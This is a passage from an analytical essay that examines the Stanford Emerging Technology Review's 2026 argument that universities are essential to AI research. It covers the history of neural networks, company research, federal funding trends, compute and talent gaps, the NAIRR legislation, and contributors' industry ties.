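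Companies joined in earlier than Widom's example suggests. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained a network with several layers to read handwritten zip codes. It worked well, but for the next 20 years most researchers lacked the data and computing power to go much further.

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton presented ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used it to train a network called AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics chips, which were made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet got 15.3% of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

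After that much of the leading work moved into companies. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a Google project. A year later Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hennessy, one of the Review's advisers, said this paper "completely changed the field" in The Stanford Review's *The Review Interviews President Emeritus John Hennessy*. (The Stanford Review is a student newspaper with no connection to Widom's project.)

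Widom's example therefore holds up well for the first 50 years and less well since 2012. A note to congressional staff in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits "decades of publicly funded, curiosity-driven research" with seeding the breakthroughs behind today's leading systems. That is fair, except that "curiosity-driven" is only half right. The US Navy hoped for useful machines when it paid for some of the earliest work, including Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron at a Cornell laboratory in the late 1950s. But no company could have sold a perceptron at a profit, which is closer to Widom's point.

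Neural networks are also an example chosen after they had succeeded. The co-chairs admit in the foreword that fundamental research often fails. A senator can't learn from one famous success how many failures the public paid for, or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

### Can companies do fundamental research?

The co-chairs go further in the foreword than Widom did on stage, writing that universities and national laboratories are the only institutions that do frontier research without regard for profit or foreseeable use. That claim was doubtful long before AI, since Claude Shannon founded information theory at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1948.

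The claim that research with no commercial value depends on universities is more doubtful now. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. He considered pairs of points exactly one unit apart on a flat surface, and conjectured that the highest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A company cannot sell this result, and company models have since settled other open problems.

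Widom could reply that Erdős asked the question out of curiosity, and that OpenAI presumably had a commercial reason to answer it, since the company can use hard mathematics to test and advertise the reasoning ability it sells. Both points are reasonable, but they shift the argument from what companies can discover to why they do research, and a proof is just as useful whatever the motive.

A better defence of universities is that companies do this work only as long as it suits them. AT&T could afford Bell Labs because it had a telephone monopoly, and the laboratory shrank in the decades after the government broke up the company in 1984. Companies also share less. Outside mathematicians could check OpenAI's proof, but they couldn't examine the internal model that produced it.

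Widom said that companies "might not be aiming" at sustainability and disease in the way universities are, but some companies clearly are aiming at disease. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists, many of them in universities, had been filling since 1971. Its success, like that of companies using neural networks, built on decades of academic work.

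Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist, gives a better example of a neglected problem, which is understanding how AI works. In Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025), he argues that companies concentrate on performance and that the engineering of AI is far ahead of the science. He leads a project with 17 principal investigators at 12 universities, who are studying how a system's training data, design and learning process combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. They will publish everything they find. Some companies, including Anthropic, also study how their models work internally, but they are not obliged to publish what they learn.

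### The warning in the 2026 foreword

The co-chairs say American innovation depends on government, companies and universities. The government pays for fundamental research, universities carry it out and publish it, and companies build on the results. This arrangement goes back to Vannevar Bush, who ran American science during the Second World War and then proposed that the federal government fund the best university ideas. In a discussion published by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, one of Zegart's colleagues said the government had got the return it wanted. The co-chairs' best-known example is Google, which grew out of a federal grant that Stanford professors were using to study digital libraries in 1993, when there were about a hundred websites.

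They warn that the universities' part in this is increasingly at risk and that "there is no plan B." Their main figures are about money:

- Federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.66% in 2016.
- The United States once spent a larger share of its GDP on research than any other country, and now ranks eighth.
- China's spending on basic research is growing six times as fast as America's, and will overtake it by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

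The first figure is weaker than it looks. It starts at the height of the space race, when the government was paying to develop rockets as well as to support university science, and stops in 2016. The American economy more than quadrupled over that period, so federal research spending rose after inflation even as its share of GDP fell. The forecast for China extends the trend of 2012 to 2024, which may not last. It also leaves out the cuts that the Trump administration proposed for 2026, which would bring the crossover closer. The co-chairs say that 2024 was the first year China passed the United States in the Nature Index, a count of papers in 82 leading journals, but the article they cite appeared in May 2023.

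The warning doesn't depend on this flawed evidence. Congress promised large increases in funding for basic research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but the co-chairs note that the government later scrapped them. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, began cancelling grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled grants dealt with detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

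The co-chairs accept that private funding has grown a great deal, but they argue that it is a limited substitute because investors rightly expect a return and so favour shorter-term research that is likely to lead to a product. This applies Widom's argument about curiosity to the people who fund research.

The economist John Taylor, then still a co-chair, sounded less worried in 2023. The first edition had already warned that academia was losing talent and influence to industry, but Taylor told The Stanford Daily that he did not immediately see a growing disconnect. He had left Stanford for government four times, and said "there's more connectivity than people realize." But he was talking about economists, who can return to their universities after public service. His experience doesn't really count against the warning, because AI researchers who leave for companies may not come back.

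### Compute and talent

Widom's point about compute has held up best. The co-chairs write that in 2024 Princeton said it would buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, while Meta planned to have 350,000, at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

Companies build most of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Of the 95 released in 2025, companies built 87, universities and companies built five together, and universities alone built one. The models are chosen by hand, partly for state-of-the-art performance, which favours whoever has the most chips, so the list is a poor measure of good academic work on a smaller scale.

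Stanford has its own cluster, Marlowe, which opened to the university's researchers in January 2025. It has 248 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *Marlowe*. By the end of August 2026 it had delivered three million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*. Meta's 350,000 chips could deliver the same number of GPU-hours in under nine hours.

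Marlowe is still useful. More than 200 research groups had used it by November 2026. That September, Jure Leskovec's team reserved 192 of its chips for a week to train a model of a living cell. Another team showed it could train an 80-billion-parameter network inspired by the brain. Neither project was meant to build a better chatbot, and the cell model is close to what Widom had in mind when she talked about human health.

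Hennessy thinks universities can leave some work to companies. "We don't have to build the giant foundational LLMs [large language models]," he told The Stanford Review. But he thought access to high-end compute would be crucial in other areas, and he agreed with Li that universities were falling behind. Waiting for cheaper chips may not help much. Mark Horowitz, who chairs Stanford's electrical engineering department, said at the Capitol launch in 2026 that improvements in computing had been levelling off, so more computing now costs more money, according to the Hoover Institution's write-up.

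One way to innovate differently is to get more out of small models. Yejin Choi, who joined Stanford HAI in January 2025, wants small language models to reason as well as large ones, according to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026). The AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, developed outside the universities by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4, a leading model in 2025, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It did so mainly because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. The model is still behind the leaders of late 2026, but it is cheap enough for a university to study.

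Another way is to change how academics work. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science programme, which had been running Marlowe. James Landay, who directs the merged institute, wants teams of 20 to 30 people that include professional engineers, instead of the usual laboratory of five. He calls this "team science at scale" in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026). Such teams would make a university work more like a company, and the engineers' salaries would need funding.

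Universities are short of people as well as chips. More than 70% of those who earned AI doctorates at American universities in 2022 took jobs in industry, the co-chairs write, which leaves fewer to teach the next generation. Universities used to replace some of them with people from abroad, but the AI Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017. Although universities still need teachers, some of the movement into industry is a sign of their success. Levin, Stanford's president, has pointed out that the founders of Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are Stanford alumni, according to Stanford Report (2025).

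### Public compute

The main public remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and software. At the Washington launch in 2024, Zegart described it as a way to give universities and civil society what "only a handful of companies" had, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. NSF began a pilot that same month. The pilot has relied partly on companies, including its partners Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

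The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent. In September it announced an operations centre that supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin will lead, as Government Executive reported.

Congress has moved more slowly. The CREATE AI Act would establish the resource in law. Two House members, one from each party, reintroduced it in April 2025, according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). It has since passed the full House Science Committee, the latest step shown in the committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Senator Young and three colleagues reintroduced a Senate version in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). A broader draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026),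 includes a section on the resource. The current administration extended the programme, but until one of these bills becomes law, a future administration could close it about as easily.

### How impartial are the professors?

Widom contrasted her faculty's explanations with a news report. A professor who earns nothing from a product has less reason to oversell it, but several people associated with the Stanford Emerging Technology Review have interests in technology companies. Hennessy chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. The Review's website also lists Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, the venture capitalist Mary Meeker, and Thomas Siebel, the founder of the AI company C3.ai, as contributors, but doesn't give their roles. Rice was a director of C3.ai when it filed to go public in 2020.

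The engineering school also has close ties to industry. Li holds a professorship named after Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and Horowitz holds chairs named after the founders of Fortinet and Yahoo. In May 2025 Widom opened a centenary event at which Rice presented the Review and Hennessy interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, according to the programme in Stanford Engineering's *AI and the Future of Computing* (2025).

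A named chair is weak evidence of influence, because the donor has usually handed over the money already and can't take it back if the professor turns critical. Continuing support gives a company more leverage. Google and OpenAI, for example, are among the supporters of the AI Index, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), and could stop paying. Their support did not prevent the 2026 Index from naming both among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models.

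The Review's best defense is that tenured professors, not the advisers, lead the technical chapters. This protects the chapters from the most obvious kind of pressure, though the professors present their fields to the advisory board in seminars. Professors can also have interests of their own. Li co-founded an AI company, World Labs, in 2024, and the co-chairs proudly list Alphabet and Nvidia among the companies that Stanford's faculty, researchers and former students have started. Someone who studies AI out of curiosity may also own shares in AI companies, and readers can allow for that only if the contributors disclose it.

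Professors are least impartial about universities. The three people who signed the 2026 foreword all work for a university, and they argue that the government should spend more on the kind of research universities do. They acknowledge some failings and write that universities must regain the trust of the American people. Even so, a congressional aide who trusts Stanford to explain how a chip works should get a second opinion on the research budget.
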